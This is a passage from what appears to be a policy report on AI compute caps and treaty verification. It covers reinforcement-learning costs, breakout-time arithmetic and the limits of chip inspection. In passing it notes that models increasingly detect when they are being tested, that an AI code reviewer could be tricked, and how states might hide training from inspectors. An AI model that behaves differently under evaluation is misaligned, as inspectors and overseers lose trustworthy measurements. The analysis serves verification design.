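4. It adjusted the parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked solutions to imitate. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

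The comparison in the third step is the group-relative method, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. The critic is often as large as the main model. DeepSeek replaced its prediction with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

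Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step pushes the model towards the four correct answers. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A model therefore has to solve a task occasionally before this method can make it reliable.

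Dropping the critic reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. These are the current model and a reference copy used to keep it from drifting too far. However, this approach requires more inference, because the average is only useful if the group of answers is large enough. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) says groups typically need at least 64 answers to be as stable as PPO, although DeepSeek managed with 16.

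### What R1 and M1 cost

DeepSeek put the cost of R1 at $294,000, for 147,000 H800 hours at $2 each. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. The total leaves out the pretraining of V3, on which DeepSeek built both models, and earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that MiniMax's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 chip-hours.

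Converting these hours to FLOP requires an estimate of utilisation. Epoch AI assumes 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic speed. With the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

R1 and R1-Zero: 147,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

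MiniMax-M1: 258,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × (0.05 to 0.20) ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1's reinforcement learning added 0.8–3% to that. For M1, MiniMax first continued pretraining an older model with 45.9 billion active parameters on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The reinforcement learning added 2–9% to this, and a smaller percentage to the model's total pretraining compute.

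*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 3.75% for R1-Zero alone. This matches the chip-hour ratio, and the FLOP ratio is probably lower because utilisation was poor. Reinforcement learning would therefore use a larger share of a cap set in chip-hours than of one set in FLOP.

M1 was cheap to train partly because of its efficient attention and a new training rule, CISPO. MiniMax found that the usual rules dropped some rare but important words, such as "however" and "wait", that a model uses when it starts to reconsider its reasoning. CISPO keeps them, and in a test on one of Alibaba's Qwen models it matched a competing method in half the training steps. Khatri and colleagues, at Meta and several universities, then adopted CISPO in their own training recipe, along with MiniMax's fix for small numerical mismatches between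 the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model on them.

### The growing share of post-training

Post-training was a rounding error in V3's budget and is now a substantial cost:

| Model | Release | Post-training cost relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, with R1-Zero | January 2025 | 5.5% | Chip-hours |
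| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% | DeepSeek's statement |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | About 13% | Estimate from dollar cost |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | About 21% | Estimate from dollar cost |

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists too little post-training compute as one of three reasons open models were falling behind closed ones. DeepSeek saw steady improvement as it used more compute for reinforcement learning, and expected further increases to help.

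The estimates for Xiaomi's two models start from *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and trained on 30 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At V3's speed per chip and $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $12.4 million. The same calculation gives $7.1 million for Flash. The percentages are rough because Xiaomi may have used different chips at different prices, and they leave out a training phase between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

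Each of Xiaomi's training steps used about 25,000 answers, compared with 512 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The answers averaged between 110,000 and 150,000 tokens because the model was working through long agent tasks. During reinforcement learning, Pro's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

American labs have moved in the same direction. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. This is a marketing firm's account of one specialised coding model, so it doesn't establish that frontier labs generally now spend more on post-training than on pretraining.

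There is some evidence that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rises with the total budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where software can check every move. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Their largest pretraining runs were about 150,000 times smaller than V4-Pro's, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

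The same experiments show why a pretraining cap would still have some effect. Models with more pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning and also improved faster during it. The researchers found the same pattern in a mathematics model with a billion parameters. Labs under a pretraining cap could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, but they would gain less from each unit of compute than they would with a better base model.

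### New post-training for V4-Flash

DeepSeek's revised V4-Flash shows how much post-training can improve an existing model. The company released a preview in April 2026 and replaced it with a version dated 31 July. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the architecture and number of parameters stayed the same and that DeepSeek credited most of the improvement to new fine-tuning.

| Test | V4-Flash, April | V4-Flash, July | V4-Pro, April |
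|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 40 | 50 | 44 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.8% | 82.7% | – |

V4-Pro used almost four times as much pretraining compute as V4-Flash but scored only four points higher on the index in April. The new post-training raised V4-Flash's score by ten points. Post-training especially improves performance on the agent and coding tasks that dominate this index, so the gain might be smaller on other tests. V4-Pro would presumably also benefit from the new post-training.

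DeepSeek didn't explain what it changed between the April and July versions. It may have done more reinforcement learning, used better tasks, or trained on answers from a stronger model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek was querying Claude heavily in July, so distillation could have contributed, but the timing alone is weak evidence. If the new post-training used a tenth to a fifth as much compute as pretraining, in line with other recent models, it took no more than about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A cap that counted only pretraining would have treated the two versions as the same model.

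### Buying capability at run time

A developer can also improve results without changing the model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each question.

DeepSeek tested longer reasoning with V3.2-Speciale, a variant with a weaker penalty for long answers. The table gives each model's score, with the average length of its output in brackets:

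| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5% (19,000 tokens) | 99.2% (27,000) | 97.5% (16,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | 83.3% (18,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 37.7% (15,000) |

Speciale caught up with Gemini in mathematics by writing up to two and a half times as much text. On Humanity's Last Exam it wrote more than twice as much and still scored seven points lower, probably because longer reasoning can't supply facts a model never learned. Speciale was also trained differently from V3.2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But *DeepSeek-V4* reports a similar pattern in the April models. With a larger thinking budget, V4-Flash came close to V4-Pro in reasoning but stayed behind in knowledge and on the hardest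 agent tasks.

The best-known estimate of the exchange rate between training and inference comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines it. Ord used two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%. That is 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference and 16.5 for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. To gain 60 points from reinforcement learning alone would take:

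60 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute

Ord rounds the second slope to half of the first, so it takes four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much, to match a hundredfold increase in inference. With either figure for the slope, the multiple is in the thousands.

Epoch AI doubts the number because the charts have few data points and no figures on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the budget. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their improved recipe had more than twice the slope of the group-relative method. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation reduces the multiple from 4,300 to about 65, so the exchange rate is too uncertain to write into an agreement. Ord and Epoch AI agree that when a model can already solve a task with more inference, adding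 inference often takes less compute than more training.

Training a model uses compute once, but inference uses it every time the model answers. V4-Flash needs about 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP to write a 50,000-token answer, leaving out attention. Its pretraining compute would be enough for about 19 million answers that each used a hundred times as much inference. A chatbot company with 100 million daily users would use that up within hours, but a government that wanted a few thousand very good answers, for example to design a weapon or plan research, would need less than 0.1% of it.

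The cost of inference also falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. Some of this decline comes from cheaper chips and newly trained models, so an agreement that restricted both would probably slow it. Methods such as DeepSeek's compressed attention would still reduce costs.

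### Where the gains flatten

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They found that the gains follow an S-curve:

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used, C_mid is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times achieves 99%, so the second tenfold increase adds only about 8 percentage points.

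The ceiling applies to one model, one method and one set of tasks. MiniMax's numerical fix raised it from 52% to 61% of problems solved in one experiment, without extra chips. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. The researchers found that some methods that look better in small trials do worse with more compute. A lab with few chips for experiments could easily choose one of these methods.

Repeated attempts have a different limit. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

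1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. But if it never succeeds, more attempts don't help. Someone also has to recognise the successful answer, which is easy when a program can test it and hard when the test is a laboratory experiment. Taking the most common answer avoids the need for a test, but it only works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

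The gains from reinforcement learning and repeated attempts partly overlap, so adding them together would overstate what a lab could achieve under a pretraining cap. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning made the models much better at solving a puzzle on the first try. For the larger models, it hardly changed the chance of solving the puzzle at least once in 16 tries, and additional pretraining often raised that chance more. Shen and colleagues did find hard puzzles where reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the model had almost never made before, so it can do more than make existing skills reliable.

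A lab's potential progress under a pretraining cap also depends on which capability is forbidden. Software can check whether a simulated attack on a computer network has succeeded, and Xiaomi already includes cybersecurity among its reinforcement learning tasks. Few questions in experimental biology can be tested so quickly. A pretraining cap is therefore likely to protect less against hacking models than against models that help with biological weapons.

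### What each limit has to count

An agreement that caps training has to specify whether post-training counts and, if so, which parts. In Xiaomi's reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating answers accounted for 43.8% of the cost, grading them for 12.7%, and updating the parameters for 43.5%. Generating and grading are technically inference. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss more than half of the cost.

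The agreement also has to specify whether a model's total compute includes the compute used to train its ancestors. Moonshot pretrained K2 with 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, then trained it further with about the same amount to make Kimi K2.5. Under a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, K2.5 would be legal only if each run counted separately. Adding the runs together makes more sense, because the finished model benefits from both.

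It can be complicated to trace which models' compute contributed to another model. For V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. The specialists' compute contributed to the final model even though their parameters didn't go into it. V3 and R1 are harder to account for because each contributed to the other. A workable rule would count each block of compute only once for every model it helped to produce, even when two models contributed to each other. The rule would also need to specify whether to count a teacher model from another company.

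Experiments and discarded runs also add to the compute needed to develop a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open American model, reports that post-training took about nine days. The developers ran each stage several times because researchers still have little theory for choosing the settings, and they also spent a good deal of compute testing intermediate versions. Epoch AI thinks that, counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

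The table shows what four possible limits would cover:

| Use of chips | Cap on pretraining | Cap on all training of one model | Cap that includes ancestors and teachers | National ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parameter updates in post-training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating and grading answers in post-training | No | If the rule says so | If the rule says so | Yes |
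| Post-training of specialist models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments and discarded runs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Running the finished model | No | No | No | Yes |

A national ceiling covers every row because every use needs chips, but it limits only the total. At $2 an hour, Xiaomi's $2.6 million would pay for 1.3 million chip-hours, which a country with a million chips could supply in under an hour and a half. A ceiling also leaves a country with the models it trained before the agreement, and it could go on improving them with the chips it was allowed to keep.

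Counting chips in H100-equivalents understates how useful China's H20s are for generating text, which is a large part of reinforcement learning and nearly all of inference. Under a pretraining cap, those chips would therefore be much more useful than their share of a national ceiling suggests. Agent training also runs its practice environments on ordinary servers, which a ceiling on AI chips wouldn't count. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's system can run hundreds of thousands of these environments at once.

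Limiting inference separately would be difficult because the same chips can serve customers one day and generate answers for reinforcement learning the next. Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing to enforce a training cap that includes post-training, but only how many chips there are to enforce a national ceiling.

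## What inspectors who count chips cannot see

Inspectors could start counting chips soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that physical inspections of data centres, chip factories and storage sites are already feasible, though they are labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. Other evidence can cover the time between visits. Sales records show where chips went, and satellites can spot large buildings and their power supplies. Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. A quick reply means the chip is nearby, because no signal travels faster than light. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses this technique for export controls and suggests that such tools could later be used for international agreements.

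Electrical measurements can show what kind of work the chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a classifier used the current that chips draw to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on model families it had not been trained on. Operators could still try to hide training by running it on spare capacity alongside declared inference.

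Inspectors can't measure a lab's compute efficiency by counting its chips, because efficiency depends on code, training recipes, data and what the researchers know. Two labs that run the same chips at the same power for the same number of days look alike from outside, even if one uses its compute more efficiently.

### Why methods are hard to inspect

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND study of how labs could protect "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from theft. It is the most detailed study of where this knowledge is held. The researchers consulted 20 experts around a workshop in May 2025, searched the literature, and compared the experts' ratings of attackers' abilities with their ratings of the defences.

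Researchers list 44 ways to steal an insight. Most would also work on model weights, but six are specific to insights, including drawing information out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. These simple methods work because an insight can be very short. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

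They also define five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The weakest attacker is an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000, and the strongest is a state operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The two lowest levels mostly require ordinary good practice. The third divides research so that employees know only the parts they need. The fifth calls for isolated buildings, travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site.

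Arms control inspectors can't count or seal an algorithmic insight that fits into a sentence and exists in many copies. Some insights would be easier to detect than others. A model's outputs and speed may reveal part of its architecture, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

Training methods may be hard to inspect even though they are easy to steal. A thief needs to learn only one useful method, but an inspector who wants to know how fast a state could break out has to be confident that the state has no better method than the ones it has shown, and finding more methods never proves that. Good security also makes inspection harder, because when a lab restricts each employee to part of the work, few of them could tell an inspector how efficient the whole training recipe is.

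Developing a new method often leaves little physical evidence either. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s could do that much work in:

10^21 ÷ (8 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or 3.6 days

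Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Methods whose gains grow with scale are easier to detect, because a lab has to test them in larger runs to learn how much they help.

### What papers, weights and tests reveal

Reading papers is the easiest way to estimate efficiency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set a precedent by routinely analysing scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. DeepSeek's report on V3 gave enough detail to calculate the model's training compute and utilisation. But papers reveal only what labs choose to publish, and a government that planned to cheat would keep its best methods unpublished.

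Open weights allow a partial check on the papers. Anyone who downloads a model can work out the FLOP needed per token from its parameter count and architecture. The weights don't show how many tokens the lab trained on, so the estimate of Kimi K3's pretraining compute has a twofold range, even though K3 is one of the best-documented models in the world. The efficiency multiplier that analysts are trying to measure may be no larger than that range.

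If inspectors know how much compute a model was trained with, they can estimate the efficiency multiplier from its test results without seeing the training methods, though distillation would inflate the estimate. For agreements meant to hold capabilities steady, Scher proposes a similar check, in which inspectors would look for gains that the declared compute can't explain.

Such tests are possible today but imprecise, because researchers can't yet predict well how compute and data turn into capabilities, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Scher therefore treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that inspectors must confirm they are testing the model the lab trained or deployed. Protected areas on today's chips could help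 confirm this, but they may not withstand attacks by a determined state.

Even a perfect test shows only that a lab is at least as efficient as its best declared model. The lab may have better methods that it hasn't used, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. For example, one reading of OpenAI's pretraining-loss record is that the company had two years of research it had not yet used in a large run.

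### Checking the records of a training run

Tests are worth little if the declared compute is false. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, set out six ways to check what thousands of chips have been doing over several months. Each would help with efficiency in a different way:

| Approach | What it could show about efficiency | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
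|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data a declared run used, and its exact compute | Code, data and weights, if the protection fails | Some features are common; none is proven against a hostile state |
| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared run | Contents of the traffic | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors, with reruns of samples | Total compute used, and whether the declared run is genuine | Code and data during the rerun | Technical problems remain; trusted computers still to be built |
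| Whistleblower programmes | Undeclared runs and unused methods | Whatever the employee reports | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Undeclared runs and unused methods | Limited by the agreed questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Anything that spies can find | No agreed limit | In use |

Rerunning samples is the most direct check on a training run. The lab keeps its code, its data and copies of the model saved at many points during the run. Inspectors choose some stretches at random, repeat the calculations on chips they trust, and see whether they arrive at nearly the same model. They don't need to repeat much. If they rerun a share f of the records and k of the records are false, the chance of catching at least one is:

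1 − (1 − f)^k

If inspectors reran one record in a thousand, they would have only about a 10% chance of catching a lab with 100 false records. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 false records and to over 99% with 5,000, so large frauds are much riskier than small ones. But a lab might be able to forge records of work it never did that still pass the rerun, so Baker and colleagues think inspectors would need further tests against forgery.

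Protecting the lab's secrets is a bigger obstacle. If the inspectors control the chips used for the rerun, they can be sure which program is running, but the lab has to trust them with its code. Limiting how fast data can leave the inspectors' computer protects a model's weights very well but does almost nothing to protect insights, such as a new training method. Through a hidden leak of 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would take about 250 years to get out, while a one-page description of the method, at 3,000 characters, would take 24 seconds.

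The lab could instead do the rerun on its own computers and show the inspectors only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data that change if anyone alters it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Inspectors could later demand the original data for any hash, and a separate facility would check it without revealing the contents. Engineers still have to build a demonstration device, which the researchers expect to take a small team a few months. This would protect the lab's methods, but inspectors would learn less about them.

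Efficiency also affects how accurate these checks must be. Sensors outside a chip can only estimate how much it computed, so some work will always be unaccounted for. If that share is 1% of a million H100s, a state could secretly use 10,000 chips, which would do the work of 40,000 with an efficiency multiplier of 4. Baker and colleagues expect such sensors to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, before more efficient methods make the unaccounted share dangerous.

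Scher suggests looking for new methods when a state needs large clusters. A secret team could develop a method on a few dozen hidden chips, but would have to bring it to a monitored data centre to train a frontier model. Inspectors there could have an AI system read all the training code and report only whether it contains an unknown method. This would protect the lab's secrets, provided that nobody can trick the AI reviewer. The approach works well against a state that cheats while pretending to comply, but gives no warning if a state saves its new methods until it openly breaks the agreement.

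### Auditors, interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors have to ask people to learn about unused methods. American nuclear plants have had full-time government inspectors on site since 1978, and something similar has begun in AI. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices and access to internal tools but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

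METR had such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Treaty inspectors could work in the same way, examining the evidence and publishing only a verdict.

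METR had good access, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a company and an evaluator it invited can disagree about such a threshold, two rival governments would probably disagree about an efficiency multiplier. Anthropic would also be unlikely to show Chinese inspectors what it redacted for competitive reasons.

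Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI projects also involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding those from Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

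Far fewer people may know about a secret method than about a whole model. A government could restrict the method to a handful of vetted researchers, and as AI systems do more of the research, even fewer people will need to know it. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most in countries where reporting a violation is dangerous. Interviews also have to stay within agreed questions, or they become a way to collect the other side's methods.

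### The less visible multiplier is American

For now, these problems make American labs harder to assess than Chinese ones. Chinese labs publish many of their weights and describe much of their method in technical reports. Leading American labs publish little of either, which is why Epoch AI could estimate the training compute of DeepSeek's R1 but only guess at that of OpenAI's o1. Chinese analysts trying to judge OpenAI's efficiency have mostly test results, prices and rumours to work from.

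Chinese labs aren't open about everything. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies transparency scores out of 100. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30, while the paper's figures imply an average of about 40 for Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. But the index covers many things that have little to do with efficiency, such as energy use, government contracts and policies on user data. DeepSeek is open mostly about its architecture and training methods, which are central to the multiplier. Like nearly every other company, it is much less open about its training data, which also affects the multiplier.

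Because the American chip stock is larger, American secrecy matters more than Chinese secrecy. If American labs had secret methods that made them 1.5 times as efficient as outsiders believed, their 14 million H100-equivalents would do the work of 21 million. The extra 7 million is nearly four times the stock inside China. Under an agreement that relied on today's public information, Beijing would be much less certain about American breakout time than Washington would be about China's.

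An agreement might also stop Chinese labs from publishing their research. Under a limit on chips, better methods would be one of the few lawful ways to get ahead, so labs would lose more by sharing them. If inspectors used papers to judge how efficient a country was, its government would have another reason to block publication. And if the agreement restricted research as well as chips, inspectors might have to approve papers before they were published.

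The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Later that month Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek said on 3 December that it would keep releasing open-weight models, though each open release will now need its own approval, separate from approval for its online service.

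These measures mostly concern weights, not papers, and Chinese labs benefit from reading one another's papers. But the labs could share methods privately, with the government's help, and keep most of that benefit. Negotiators would be unwise to assume that DeepSeek will still be publishing its reports a few years into an agreement.

### The comparison with nuclear weapon designs

One reasonable objection is that nuclear agreements have worked even though inspectors don't see weapon designs. The IAEA keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, inspects sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. It doesn't need the designs because nobody can build a bomb without the material. Likewise, nobody can train a frontier model without a large number of chips. The reason for secrecy is also similar, since an inspector who learned a bomb design or a training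 method could pass it on. American law classifies information about nuclear weapon design by default.

The comparison with nuclear material fails because nobody knows of a minimum amount of compute that a given AI capability requires. Physics does set a minimum amount of material for a bomb. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, may be enough. Critics say a skilled designer could manage with several times less, but the IAEA has used these figures for decades. If AI methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls to 1/243 of its starting level in five years. Restrictions on chips would probably slow that progress, because labs could run fewer experiments, but they wouldn't stop it.

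Nuclear tests are also more distinctive than tests of a new training method. An underground explosion shakes the ground, although in 1963 seismologists couldn't always tell one from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to settle doubtful cases and the United States wanted seven. The two countries couldn't agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. The closest equivalent in AI is trying a new method in a large training run, which looks like any other run from outside. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to look at the code, which is what the lab most wants to hide.

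Daley compares AI with missile silos and fermenters. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, so states can count them from a distance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. AI data centres are nearly as visible as silos, but their use is almost as ambiguous as a fermenter's. Better monitoring might not resolve that ambiguity. Daley argues that the more an inspector can infer from a piece of data, the less willing a government will be to hand it over, and that opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand still more access.

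How much doubt to accept is a political decision, but joint technical work can narrow the dispute. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later used many of the group's ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants the United States and China to do similar work on AI in much shorter cycles. They would test what each monitoring system detects and what confidential information it leaks before either country commits to a negotiating position.

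## Breakout times recalculated with efficiency included

Inspectors can't measure the efficiency multiplier exactly, so negotiators will have to work with a range. They can still calculate how much that range changes the breakout time. If a forbidden capability requires an amount C of effective compute, the final training run takes:

time = C ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × efficiency multiplier)

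In the examples below, a multiplier of 1 stands for the methods that the country with more chips had when the agreement began.

Suppose C is 10^27 FLOP. That is about two and a half times the largest training run known in mid-2025, for xAI's Grok 3, according to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*. If Country B has 500,000 H100s and runs them at 40% utilisation, it needs:

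10^27 ÷ (500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

Country A has 4 million H100s, eight times as many, and needs 7.2 days. The table shows what happens as Country B's methods improve, first while Country A keeps its old methods and then after it has learned Country B's:

| Country B's multiplier | Country B's time (days) | Country A's time, old methods (days) | Ratio | Country A's time, same methods (days) | Ratio |
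|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 | 7.2 | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 7.2 | 4 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 14.5 | 7.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 8 |

Once Country A learns the same methods, the ratio returns to eight, but Country B's breakout time stays short. This matters if Country A plans to respond to a violation by racing to the same capability. If both countries use the original methods, Country A could start 51 days late and still finish first. If Country B has a multiplier of 4, Country A can start only seven days late, or 13 if it has learned the same methods.

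Correcting for general progress reduces the estimate from four to seven times to two to four times. Part of that comes from distillation, and a breakout beyond the permitted models would lose much of that part. The rows for 1 and 2 are therefore the most likely to apply to a breakout from a working agreement, though a cautious planner would also prepare for 4.

Comparing whole countries assumes that each government can pool its labs' chips. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give an American national project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing project, even without new power plants. The size of a lab's training runs before an agreement is therefore a poor guide to what its government could do in a breakout.

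### Research before the final run

The 58 days cover only the final run, which may be the short part of a breakout. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. If Country B needed experiments in the same proportion, its 500,000 chips would be busy for:

58 ÷ 0.096 ≈ 600 days

With Z.ai's share of 12.3%, the total would be about 470 days. A state that already had a complete recipe could skip most of this research, while one that needed a new kind of model might have to do more. Stockpiling methods beforehand would therefore greatly shorten the breakout and would be hard for inspectors to notice.

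Adding chips doesn't speed up research proportionally, because some steps must happen in sequence. Berg and Ho note that scaling up involves trial runs to find problems before the big run, and suggest that such steps partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A state with twice as many chips could run larger trials or more of them at once, but its researchers would still have to wait for one result before planning the next trial.

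How much a chip shortage slows research also depends on the size of the experiments. About half of the innovations in the study that Scher cites took about 10^21 FLOP or less to develop. Country B's chips could do that in five seconds, so they would hardly limit such research. But a trial run a tenth the size of the final one would occupy all the chips for almost six days, so Country B could do only about 60 a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concludes that compute is more likely to limit research if the benefits of the most important methods appear only at large scale.

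### Progress when the chip stock stops growing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a way to estimate how a shortage of compute slows progress. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew exponentially.

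Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve according to:

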